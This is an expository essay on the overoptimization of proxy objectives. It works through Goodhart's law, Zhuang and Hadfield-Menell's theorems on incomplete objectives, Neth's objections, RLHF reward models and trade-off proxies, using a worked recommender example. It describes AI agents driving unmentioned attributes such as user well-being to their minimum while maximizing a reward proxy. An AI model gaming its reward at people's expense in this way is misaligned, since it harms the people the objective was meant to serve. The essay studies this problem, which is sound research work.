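# Avoiding overoptimization of proxy objectives: preserving attributes or correcting the objective

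## What is a proxy objective, and what does it mean to overoptimize one?

A proxy objective is a simplified goal that stands in for what people actually want. People rely on proxies when the real goal is too complicated to write down or too hard to measure. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for how well educated their pupils are, and a video platform uses minutes watched as a proxy for how satisfied its viewers are. Proxies often work well for a while. Overoptimization means continuing to raise the proxy past the point where the real goal starts to suffer.

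An *objective* is a rule that gives each outcome a score, and an *agent* is whatever acts to raise that score, such as a teacher on a bonus scheme, a company, or a computer program. An *attribute* is one feature of the world that people care about, expressed as a number where higher is better. *True utility* is how good a state of the world is for the people concerned, taking every attribute into account. The *proxy objective* is the goal the agent is actually given. An *unmentioned attribute* is one that affects true utility but does not appear in the proxy.

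Suppose a school district pays teachers a bonus based on their pupils' scores in reading and arithmetic. Parents also care about curiosity and about whether children can speak in front of a class, but no exam covers either. At first the bonus may only help, because a teacher who had been coasting now prepares her lessons. But the school day has a fixed number of hours, and once it is full, another hour of drill has to replace something else. Because of this limit, called the *resource constraint*, beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Losing the first hour of class discussion may do the pupils little harm, but losing the last one harms them more than an extra hour of drill helps. By then, scores rise while education gets worse, even though nobody has cheated and every score is accurate.

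In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the same pattern in a recommender, the software that decides which videos or posts a user sees next. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (which tracks watch time or clicks), the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. The user's attention and the space on the screen are finite, so the model caps the sum of the squared attributes at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, and the system starts from a chronological or random ranking that is high in diversity and well-being. As the recommender optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers include.

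An even split gives 5 units of each attribute and a total of 20, the highest the constraint allows. If no attribute can fall below zero, an agent that cares only about revenue and engagement quality finishes with about 7.1 units of each, none of the other two, and a total near 14. An agent tuned for watch time alone finishes with 10 units of revenue and a total of 10. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real platform, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do attribute part of the clickbait and polarization online to the gap between engagement metrics and users' wider values.

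Writers differ on how bad the outcome must be to count as overoptimization. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term for any case where further optimization of a metric is ineffective or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates these outcomes, calling the useless case weak and the harmful case strong. The harmful case is the one that matters for the choice of remedy, because someone has to stop the agent or change what it is doing, whereas an agent whose extra optimization is merely useless wastes some electricity.

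### Why objectives leave things out

Some attributes are left out of the objective because they are hard to measure. In the recommender example, revenue is easy to count, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Other attributes could be included, but nobody pays for the work of specifying them. Still others are left out because nobody thinks of them. King Midas, whose story Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell retell, forgot about food when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

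Economists studying contracts met this problem long ago. No contract covers every contingency, because drafters make mistakes, courts cannot enforce some terms, and thinking through every case takes more effort than it seems worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see close analogues in AI, where designers make errors, some sources of value are hard to measure, and engineering costs are high.

The remedy depends on which of these reasons applies. More money can solve the problem if an attribute was only expensive to specify. It helps much less if nobody has thought of the attribute, since people may notice it only once it has started to disappear.

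Proxies can still be useful. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that a proxy lets people make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure, so showing that it distorts those values doesn't prove that using it is bad all things considered. A department that counts publications may well get more good research from its staff, until they start submitting many variations on one paper. We need to explain when maximizing the proxy leads to bad outcomes, which Neth calls proxy failure.

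### Three kinds of proxy

A proxy can fall short of true utility in more than one way, and Neth separates three.

A *subset proxy* depends on some of the attributes people care about and ignores the rest. The recommender's objective is an example. It gives the agent no reason to protect diversity or well-being, so the agent can sacrifice both to increase revenue.

A *trade-off proxy* includes every attribute but may weigh them wrongly. Suppose true utility is αx + βy, where α and β say how much each attribute matters, and the designer doesn't know α or β and so uses x + y. An agent maximizing this proxy could give up too much of one attribute for a small gain in the other.

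A *correlated proxy* measures something people may not value at all, chosen because it has tended to change along with something they do value. That correlation can break down. Test scores, for example, can rise without students learning anything. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 having given her geography students the answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

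The same test score can be two of these kinds of proxy. For a parent who values arithmetic for its own sake, an arithmetic test is a subset proxy, because it captures part of the goal and omits the rest. Someone who regards the score only as evidence that a child is well educated is using a correlated proxy. The distinction matters in practice because adding the missing subjects to the exam would help the parent but do nothing about the teacher in Greenville. Most formal work on incomplete objectives, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, starts from subset proxies.

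### From monetary policy to AI

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting measures of the money supply that had moved steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships between money and incomes had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney that July, saying that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his conference paper as the first reference to what became known as Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post written in the first person as if by Goodhart, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line with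 limited empirical observation behind it and no deeper analysis. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's remark describes a correlation that fails but doesn't explain why it fails. Manheim and Garrabrant list four mechanisms. In the *regressional* one, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest scores also selects for noise that happened to raise them. In the *extremal* one, optimization leads to conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* one, the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher edits the grades. The *adversarial* one requires a second party with its own goals, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

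These differ widely in how much harm they do. With ordinary bell-curve noise, a higher score still predicts a better result, though not as good as the score suggests, so regressional error alone leads to disappointment but not disaster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends heavily on the tail of the error, that is, on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. When huge discrepancies are common enough, hard optimization can become counterproductive. Extremal error is more worrying because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. The overworked school timetable fits the extremal pattern best. While there were idle hours to fill, scores and education rose together, and anyone studying the school then would have concluded that the test was a good guide.

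A second line of thought starts from incentives. In 1975, the year of Goodhart's remark, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, an article whose title summarizes its argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled this problem mathematically sixteen years later. Their agent divides effort among several tasks, and in the main version of the model the burden of working depends only on the total attention the agent gives them. A bonus for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. As a result, the case for rewarding any one activity gets weaker as performance in the competing activities gets harder to measure, and the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when some of the output can be measured well.

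Holmstrom and Milgrom open with the dispute, live in 1991, over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in pupils' success. Opponents expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills for the narrow skills on the exam, and preferred a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom don't measure who was right about actual classrooms, but their model shows that the opponents' position is coherent, because a flat salary can work better than paying only for the part of teaching that can be observed.

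That advice transfers poorly to software. A flat salary makes sense if the teacher will teach anyway, out of habit, conscience or enjoyment. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is connected to human utility only through the objective its designers give it, so it has no decent default behaviour. Another of the 1991 findings applies better. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers can restrict what a worker does instead of rewarding the right things, and that they use such restrictions most where performance is hard to assess. Designers can likewise partly make up for a missing measure by specifying what an agent must leave alone.

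The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the AI version of the problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), in a passage that later writers keep quoting. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the solution may be highly undesirable: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that this is not obviously true in general. The claim is likely to hold when the system pushes the variables in its objective to values that would not come up naturally, and less clearly holds when it only needs to bring them to ordinary values.

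The objection is fair, since a neglected variable needs some reason to change. A resource constraint provides one. If curiosity and drill compete for the same hours, the agent can raise its score by moving hours from curiosity to drill, and it will keep doing so until curiosity reaches its *lower bound*, the lowest value that attribute can take. Whether the result is worse than the starting point depends on how low that bound is and on how much people valued the curiosity they lost.

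### Proxies in trained systems

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule that produces this number is the program's objective, and in practice it is nearly always a proxy.

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models base the reward on human judgments. People compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. Developers use those judgments to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score outputs, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A reward model is closest to a correlated proxy, because it predicts what raters would prefer and can be wrong about outputs unlike any the raters saw.

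Developers commonly add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the training objective as the model's output probabilities move away from those of its starting version. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The model is trained to maximize the reward model's score minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps it closer to its starting version. The penalty discourages departures from that version regardless of whether people would welcome or regret them.

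The strength of the optimizer matters as much as the quality of the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant note that how much these effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they think AI is especially exposed. A slightly wrong objective may do little damage when pursued by an official with limited energy, but a system that searches harder and doesn't tire can keep optimizing the proxy well past the point where it is useful.

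### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid overoptimization. One is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the agent takes every relevant attribute into account. Designers can name each attribute in the objective, or require the agent to leave unmentioned attributes, or the world at large, unchanged. This requirement is called *preservation*. For example, a district might pay for test scores on condition that the hours for music and discussion stay the same.

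The other way out is *correction*, in which people revise the agent's objective, or stop the agent, while it is working. The district pays for arithmetic this year, sees what has happened to everything else, and changes the bonus next year. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a system optimizes a fixed and known objective. He argues that this model will become progressively untenable because people cannot reliably specify objectives completely and correctly. His alternative builds on the machine's uncertainty about what the objective really is. Letting people change the objective is a related idea.

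The two remedies differ in who keeps track of what the objective leaves out. An agent that preserves these attributes must track them itself, so it needs some way to detect changes in things like community well-being that its own designers could not measure. If people correct the objective instead, they must notice a loss while there is still time to reverse it.

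## When does optimizing an incomplete objective leave people worse off?

Both remedies take effort, so we need to know when an incomplete objective does enough damage to justify them. In the school and the recommender, the damage depended on particulars, such as how full the timetable was and how much of each attribute the system started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for general conditions and prove two theorems. One identifies the state that an agent with an incomplete objective eventually reaches, and it holds very widely. The other concerns how bad that state is for people, and it needs stronger assumptions than the paper's own summary suggests.

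### The model

A state s of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. True utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. A constraint function C(s), also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, represents the limit on resources. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

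The designers can include only J of the L attributes in the proxy, where J < L. The proxy increases whenever one of these J attributes increases. The agent starts from some initial state and changes the world step by step, staying within the feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent, so the theorems have to hold for any route it takes.

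The model has no uncertainty in it and no outside events. Whatever happens to an attribute happens because of the agent.

### A numerical example

Suppose a video platform has three attributes: watch time a, quality b and well-being c. True utility is U = a + b + c, and the resource constraint is 2^a + 2^b + 2^c ≤ 24. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short, but Neth uses a constraint of the same form with two attributes. Each extra unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before, so raising quality from 2 to 3 takes 4 units of resource and raising it from 3 to 4 takes 8. The attribute values are positions on a scale, so a negative value for well-being means a worse condition than zero.

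The platform starts at (2, 3, 3.585). This uses 4 + 8 + 12 = 24 units of resource, all that is available, and gives a true utility of 8.585. The best feasible state is (3, 3, 3), with a utility of 9. So the platform starts with slightly too much well-being and too little watch time, and a modest shift of resources would help.

Now the designers tell an agent to maximize a + b. Suppose it first evens out watch time and quality, then splits whatever it takes from well-being between them.

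| Well-being c | Watch time a | Quality b | Proxy a + b | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.585 (start) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8.585 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 8.64 |
| 1.9 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 6.68 | 8.58 |
| 0 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 7.05 | 7.05 |
| −3 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 7.15 | 4.15 |
| −10 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 7.17 | −2.83 |

True utility rises to 9 and then falls, dropping below its starting level once well-being is under about 1.9. The agent stops when well-being reaches its lower bound. People end up with a utility of 7.05 if that bound is 0, 4.15 if it is −3, and −2.83 if it is −10, yet the proxy score barely differs between the three cases. When well-being is at 0, it uses only one of the 24 units of resource, so the agent does all the damage beyond that point to free up that last unit.

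### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the state of the world converges as an agent optimizes an incomplete objective, every attribute that the objective omits converges to its lower bound.

To prove this, suppose the agent settled in a state where some unmentioned attribute k was still above its lower bound. Because the constraint function strictly increases in every attribute, lowering k slightly would free some resource, which the agent could use to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy score, since the fall in k wouldn't affect it. So an agent that maximizes the proxy would not have settled in the original state.

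Suppose an agent on the imaginary platform has reached the best state, (3, 3, 3). Lowering well-being to 2.9 frees about 0.54 units of resource, enough to raise watch time to 3.09. The proxy rises from 6 to 6.09, while true utility falls from 9 to 8.994. The agent can make a similar trade at every level of well-being above the lower bound, on steadily worse terms for the people involved.

Neth observes that the proof requires the proxy, but not true utility, to increase in the attributes the proxy includes. The theorem therefore extends to correlated proxies. If people care only about x, the proxy is y, and both draw on the same resources, the agent will put all of them into y, and x will end at its lower bound. This is one possible mechanism behind Goodhart's law. The proof does require the proxy to ignore at least one attribute, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross,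 Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which even a proxy that depends on every attribute can be catastrophic.

Theorem 1 doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may be optimal. Neth gives a case where it is. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. A unit of resource adds twice as much utility when allocated to y as to x, so maximizing true utility would also drive x to its minimum. Optimizing the proxy therefore leaves people no worse off, even though it omits x, which they value.

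### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 is about when optimization becomes arbitrarily bad. It reads as follows:

Suppose that, for every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact. This is the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have true utility of at least u. Now take any u, any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that names fewer than L attributes, and any attribute k that the proxy leaves out. There is then a number B such that, if the lower bound of k is below B, maximizing the proxy eventually brings true utility to u or lower. The converse also holds. If such a B exists for every choice of u, proxy and k, then the set is compact for every u.

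The set in the theorem contains every state that is within the resource limit and at least as good as u. It is *compact* if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If it is compact, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach a state that exceeds the resource limit or is worse than u. As Neth points out, the definition ignores the lower bounds, so the condition concerns what would happen if attributes could fall without limit.

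The imaginary platform satisfies the condition. Any two attributes can total at most about 7.17, which happens when all 24 units are split evenly between them and each reaches 3.585. A state with a utility of at least u therefore needs at least u − 7.17 of every attribute. No attribute can exceed about 4.59, because that alone would take more than 24 units. So for any u, however low, the states that are reachable with 24 units and have a utility of at least u fit inside a finite box.

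To see why compactness leads to very low utility, suppose well-being can fall as far as −10, and consider the feasible states with a utility of at least 4. Because this set is compact and the proxy is continuous, one of these states has the highest proxy score, about 7.156, with well-being near −3.16. From there the agent can raise the proxy further by lowering well-being a little more and using the freed resources to increase watch time. Since no state with a utility of at least 4 scores above 7.156, an agent that gets close enough to the maximum score of 7.17 must be in a state with a utility below 4. The same argument works for any other level of utility, provided well-being can fall far enough.

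For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the set is not compact for some u. They construct an incomplete proxy and a route along which the agent raises the proxy as far as it will go while returning again and again to states with a utility of at least u. Without compactness, at least one incomplete proxy is therefore not guaranteed to do harm, though others may still do so. In Neth's example, where utility is x + 2y and the set is not compact, a designer who had named x instead of y would have got an agent that gives up 2 units of utility for every 1 it gains, without limit if y has no lower bound.

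### Sensitivity

Compactness is hard to picture in a real case, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer a condition that is closer to ordinary economics. They define the *sensitivity* of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where ∂U/∂sᵢ is the utility gained from a tiny increase in attribute i, and ∂C/∂sᵢ is the resource that the increase uses. Sensitivity is therefore the utility gained per unit of resource spent on that attribute, given the current state of the world.

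An attribute's sensitivity can fall as the attribute grows, either because people care less about each further unit or because each further unit takes more resources. Only the second reason applies on the imaginary platform. There, the sensitivity of an attribute with value v is 1/(2^v × ln 2), so it halves with each unit gained.

At the start, the sensitivities of watch time, quality and well-being are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.12. A unit of resource does three times as much good in watch time as in well-being, so the agent's first moves help. At (3, 3, 3), all three sensitivities equal 0.18 and no reallocation helps. When well-being reaches 0, its sensitivity has risen to 1.44, while those of watch time and quality have dropped to about 0.125. A unit of resource would now do 11.5 times as much good in well-being as in either of the others, but the agent keeps moving resource away from well-being.

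Falling sensitivities produce the overoptimization curve because they turn good trades into bad ones. As the agent moves resources from one attribute to another, further gains in the second become less valuable and further losses in the first become more harmful. In Neth's linear example, the sensitivities stay at 1 and 2 however far the agent goes, so a trade that is good or bad at the first step stays that way.

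Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee the set in Theorem 2 is compact: each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and tends to zero; U and C are both *additively separable*, meaning each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute each; and ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some fixed positive number. The imaginary platform fails the last condition, because lowering well-being frees less and less resource as it falls. Its set is still compact, as the finite box showed, so the conditions are not necessary.

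### How far can an attribute fall?

In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their main result is that, from any initial state, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy leaves people arbitrarily worse off. Theorem 2 is weaker, because it also requires that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. An earlier supplement to the paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), presents compactness alone as the key criterion. The published text adds a second criterion, a sufficiently low lower bound on that attribute, but the introduction's summary omits it.

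Neth bases his first objection on this gap. On the imaginary platform, suppose well-being can't fall below 0 and the starting state is (2, 2, 2), where half of the resource is unused and utility is 6. People forgot to include well-being in the objective, and the agent reduces it to 0, but utility still rises to 7.05. Compactness still holds here. People end up better off because well-being has a lower bound and they had little to lose.

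Theorem 2 implies that the agent can push people's utility below any given level if an attribute's lower bound is low enough. Whether a real attribute can fall that far depends on the attribute. Content diversity presumably has a lower bound, since a feed can't be less varied than the same video over and over. The lower bound for a community's well-being is harder to identify.

The paper's recommender example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, contrary to the caption on its graphs. The example limits the sum of the attributes' squares, and a square grows as a number moves away from zero in either direction, so taking diversity from 0 to −3 would use 9 units of resource instead of freeing any. The model requires the constraint function to increase everywhere, but this one increases only while the attributes are positive. An agent that maximizes revenue and engagement quality will therefore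 leave diversity and well-being at zero even if they could go lower, and utility will stay near 14.1. No state the constraint allows has a utility below −20.

The graphs correctly show that a platform starting with a utility above 14.1 ends up worse off, which is ordinary overoptimization. But the example doesn't illustrate unlimited loss. That would require a constraint, such as the exponential one, that keeps releasing some resource, however little, as an attribute falls.

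### Harm measured against the starting point

Neth's other main objection is that requiring compactness rules out too much. Suppose there is a limit to how bad things can get, so that true utility never goes below some number. If u is below that number, every state has a utility of at least u, and the set in Theorem 2 includes every feasible state, however low its attributes. That set is unbounded, so it isn't compact.

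This result is strange because limiting the scale doesn't help anyone. If we rescale the imaginary platform's utility to lie between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(a+b+c)), states keep the same order from best to worst, and the agent, which never sees true utility, behaves as before. If well-being can fall to −10, utility drops from 0.9998 at the start to about 0.06. People lose nearly all the utility possible on this scale, yet Theorem 2 no longer applies. Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, which is a separate reason to want a theory that allows bounded ones.

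He replaces compactness with two conditions that lead to harm by way of Theorem 1.

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy pushes all unmentioned attributes to their lower bounds, so it can't lead to such a state. The platform satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best state has well-being at 3. Neth defends the condition with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were people dividing a fixed budget, a fair settlement would give something to at least one of the people absent from the room. The condition can fail, though, when an unmentioned attribute takes so many resources to provide that people would willingly sacrifice it.

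Missing the best possible state is a mild complaint, however. Most policies miss it.

*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the status quo. It holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had never turned the agent on. On the platform, with the original starting state, Actual Balance holds exactly when the lower bound on well-being is under about 1.9. With a lower bound of 2, the agent would finish at 8.64, slightly above where it began.

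Actual Balance also requires people to know less about true utility than Compactness does. Compactness depends on how far apart states are in value, since changing the units or zero point preserves it but the squeezing in the last example does not. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, and Neth notes that the ranking may even be incomplete. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best.

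I think of these as the conditions to check.

Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the facts of the case. Neth argues that we should expect it because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and things are often the way they are for a reason, even if nobody has measured it. This is plausible for a school that has run for decades, but less so for a platform that launched last year. In a badly neglected system, like the one that starts at (2, 2, 2), the agent has little to destroy.

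Neth also defines two measures of the utility lost by maximizing a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* uses the starting state instead of the best feasible one. On the platform, with a lower bound of 0 on well-being, ideal loss is 9 − 7.05 = 1.95 and actual loss is 8.585 − 7.05, or about 1.54. With a lower bound of −10, ideal loss is 11.83 and actual loss is 11.42. If the platform starts at (2, 2, 2) with a lower bound of 0, ideal loss is still 1.95 but actual loss is −1.05, meaning that maximizing the proxy raises utility by 1.05.

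Ideal loss is the most utility that people should give up to discover their true utility and maximize that instead. If measuring well-being properly would use up the equivalent of 3 units of utility, and optimizing the proxy loses only 1.95, people are better off with the proxy. Actual loss determines whether people should run the agent at all, if the only alternative is to leave things alone.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), also measures harm against a baseline, using a true reward that always lies between −1 and 1. The baseline is the best result available from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what the designer wants. They compare this with the result of expertly maximizing a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold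 set between these two results.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid as it was, and one that acts at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. Only a competent agent can do serious damage. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes produces a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields something valuable. They write that it remains unclear whether scenarios from earlier work, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easily avoidable. Their results at least show that there is reason for concern even when utility can't fall without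 limit.

### Objections to the assumptions

The paper's four reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published it, accepted the proofs but questioned the set-up. One reviewer thought the theorems formalized simple intuitions. On this reading, Theorem 2 shows only that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. That fairly describes what the lower bound contributes, but it leaves out the useful part, that the agent has a reason to go there whichever attributes the designers named.

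The same reviewer correctly remarked that Theorem 1 relies heavily on its assumptions of strict increase. The agent must always be able to gain by lowering an unmentioned attribute. On a real platform, miserable users may leave, which reduces watch time. Below some level of well-being, further cuts would then reduce the proxy, so the agent would stop there even though its objective doesn't mention well-being. The proxy must also keep increasing in the attributes it does mention. If the designers had asked only for watch time and quality of at least 3 each, an agent at (3, 3, 3) would have had nothing to gain by lowering well-being.

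The reviewer called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption". It excludes cases where one attribute matters more when another is scarce, as rest matters more to someone who is ill. But in the published paper, Proposition 1 is the only result about overoptimization that relies on this assumption, and Theorems 1 and 2 hold without it.

Another NeurIPS reviewer rejected the framing altogether, objecting that the model seemed to assume an AI system that can perform arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test the objective for each one. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers, mapped to a single value, could capture human preferences in general.

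The point about specific tasks described the systems of 2020, and it applies less to language models that people use for almost anything. The argument also doesn't really need a general-purpose agent, since a recommender that does only one job can still trade away users' well-being if that job affects it. The doubt about preferences is harder to answer. It is a serious problem for Theorem 2, which needs numerical utilities, and a smaller one for Actual Balance, which can work with an incomplete ranking. Neither result covers people whose preferences change while the agent is running.

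Another limitation Neth raises is that real attributes also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A natural disaster can lower well-being, and competitors or regulators can stop an agent from reducing it to its minimum. The agent's lack of control might therefore prevent the worst outcome, but he thinks it unwise to count on this, because outside events can just as easily create conditions where a proxy that used to work fails.

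### How soon does the harm arrive?

All these results describe the long run, as Neth acknowledges. Theorem 1 concerns the state that the agent approaches in the limit, and the harm that follows from Theorem 2 or from Actual Balance arrives "eventually". Predicting how quickly an agent will get there requires further assumptions about the route it takes, and the model is deliberately built without them. Utility might rise for years before it falls, or it might fall from the first step, as it would on a platform that starts at (3, 3, 3).

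The route matters a great deal on the imaginary platform. Suppose well-being can fall to −10, and the agent follows the path in the table but stops when it reaches 90 percent of the highest possible proxy score. True utility is then about 8.85, which is higher than at the start. If the agent stops at 99 percent, true utility is 6.33. Gaining the last 1 percent of the proxy score lowers true utility by another 9.2 units.

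## Is it enough to name every attribute in the objective?

The most direct response to an incomplete objective is to complete it. If the proxy includes every attribute and weighs each one as people do, it is true utility, and maximizing it leads to the best feasible state. On the imaginary platform, an agent told to maximize a + b + c moves to (3, 3, 3) and stays there, because any further trade would lower its score. This is true however powerful the agent is and however far well-being could fall.

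Adding a missing attribute to the objective can help even when the list stays incomplete. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training an image generator on GenEval, an automatic test that checks whether pictures contain the requested objects. The generator often produced simplified pictures with missing backgrounds. After the researchers added a second reward based on which pictures people prefer, the generator still included the requested objects and produced richer scenes.

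But the argument for completeness needs the right weights as well as a full list, and a trade-off proxy may lack them.

### Wrong weights on the platform

Suppose the platform's designers include well-being in the proxy but undervalue it, so the agent maximizes a + b + wc, with w below 1. The agent reallocates resources until one more unit would add the same amount to the proxy whichever attribute receives it. That amount is the attribute's weight times its sensitivity, and on the platform, sensitivity is inversely proportional to the resources the attribute already uses. The agent therefore divides resources in proportion to the weights. With weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, well-being gets a fifth of the 24 units.

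| Weight on well-being | Resource it receives | Well-being c | Watch time and quality, each | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.26 | 3.26 | 8.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.19 | 3.51 | 7.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | −3.07 | 3.58 | 4.09 |

Utility on the platform started at 8.585. Optimization leaves people worse off than that if the objective gives well-being less than about 0.37 times its proper weight. Half the proper weight still raises utility, but a tenth is barely better than omitting well-being, which gave 7.05 when its lower bound was 0. Too much weight also does harm, since at ten times the proper weight, well-being takes 20 of the 24 units and utility ends at 6.32.

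So naming an attribute protects it only in proportion to its weight, and even that depends on each further unit of watch time using more resources than the last. Suppose instead that every unit of every attribute always used the same amount of resources, and that people cared less about each further unit. If well-being had a weight of 0.9 and the other two attributes each had a weight of 1, the agent would gain by moving resources out of well-being at every step, and would push it to its lower bound. This would happen even though the designers had named well-being and got its weight nearly right.

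### The worst a trade-off proxy can do

Cross and colleagues ask how bad the result can be if training guarantees that the objective includes every attribute people care about but doesn't constrain the weights. They define a trade-off proxy as any continuous function, not necessarily a weighted sum, that strictly increases in each of these attributes.

An *optimizing state* is one from which no attribute can rise without another falling. Economists call the set of such states the Pareto frontier. For a level of utility η below the best attainable, a proxy is *η-catastrophic* if expected true utility ends up at η or lower as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit, whatever the initial probability distribution over states and the method of optimizing.

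The theorem applies when the set of feasible states is bounded. An η-catastrophic trade-off proxy then exists if and only if some optimizing state has a true utility of η or less. So a trade-off proxy can take people to the worst point on the frontier, but no trade-off proxy can do worse than that.

One half of the proof shows that a state off the frontier can't maximize a trade-off proxy, because some other state has more of one attribute and no less of the rest, and so scores higher. In the other half, Cross and colleagues take any point on the frontier and construct a proxy whose contour through that point touches no other feasible state. That point is then the proxy's only maximum, so any optimizer ends up there.

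Their example is a restaurant where an agent buys the ingredients and prepares the meals. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can serve a few good meals or many cheap ones, and the efficient combinations form a frontier. One point on this frontier has the most meals and no customer satisfaction. Some proxy objective that increases with both attributes is highest at that point, so owners who hoped for a compromise could get an agent that sacrifices all customer satisfaction even though its objective rewards it.

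Suppose no attribute on the platform can fall below 0. The worst optimizing state then puts 22 units of resource into one attribute and leaves the other two at 0, for a utility of 4.46. Weights of 1, 0.04 and 0.04 are enough to produce it. An agent reaches the same state when the designers name only watch time, so naming every attribute without limiting the weights guarantees no more than naming one. Naming every attribute does rule out (0, 0, 0), which has a utility of 0, because any trade-off proxy would score almost any other state higher.

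The theorem proves that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues state, doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues consider assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but find that changing the measure of simplicity can then make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small.

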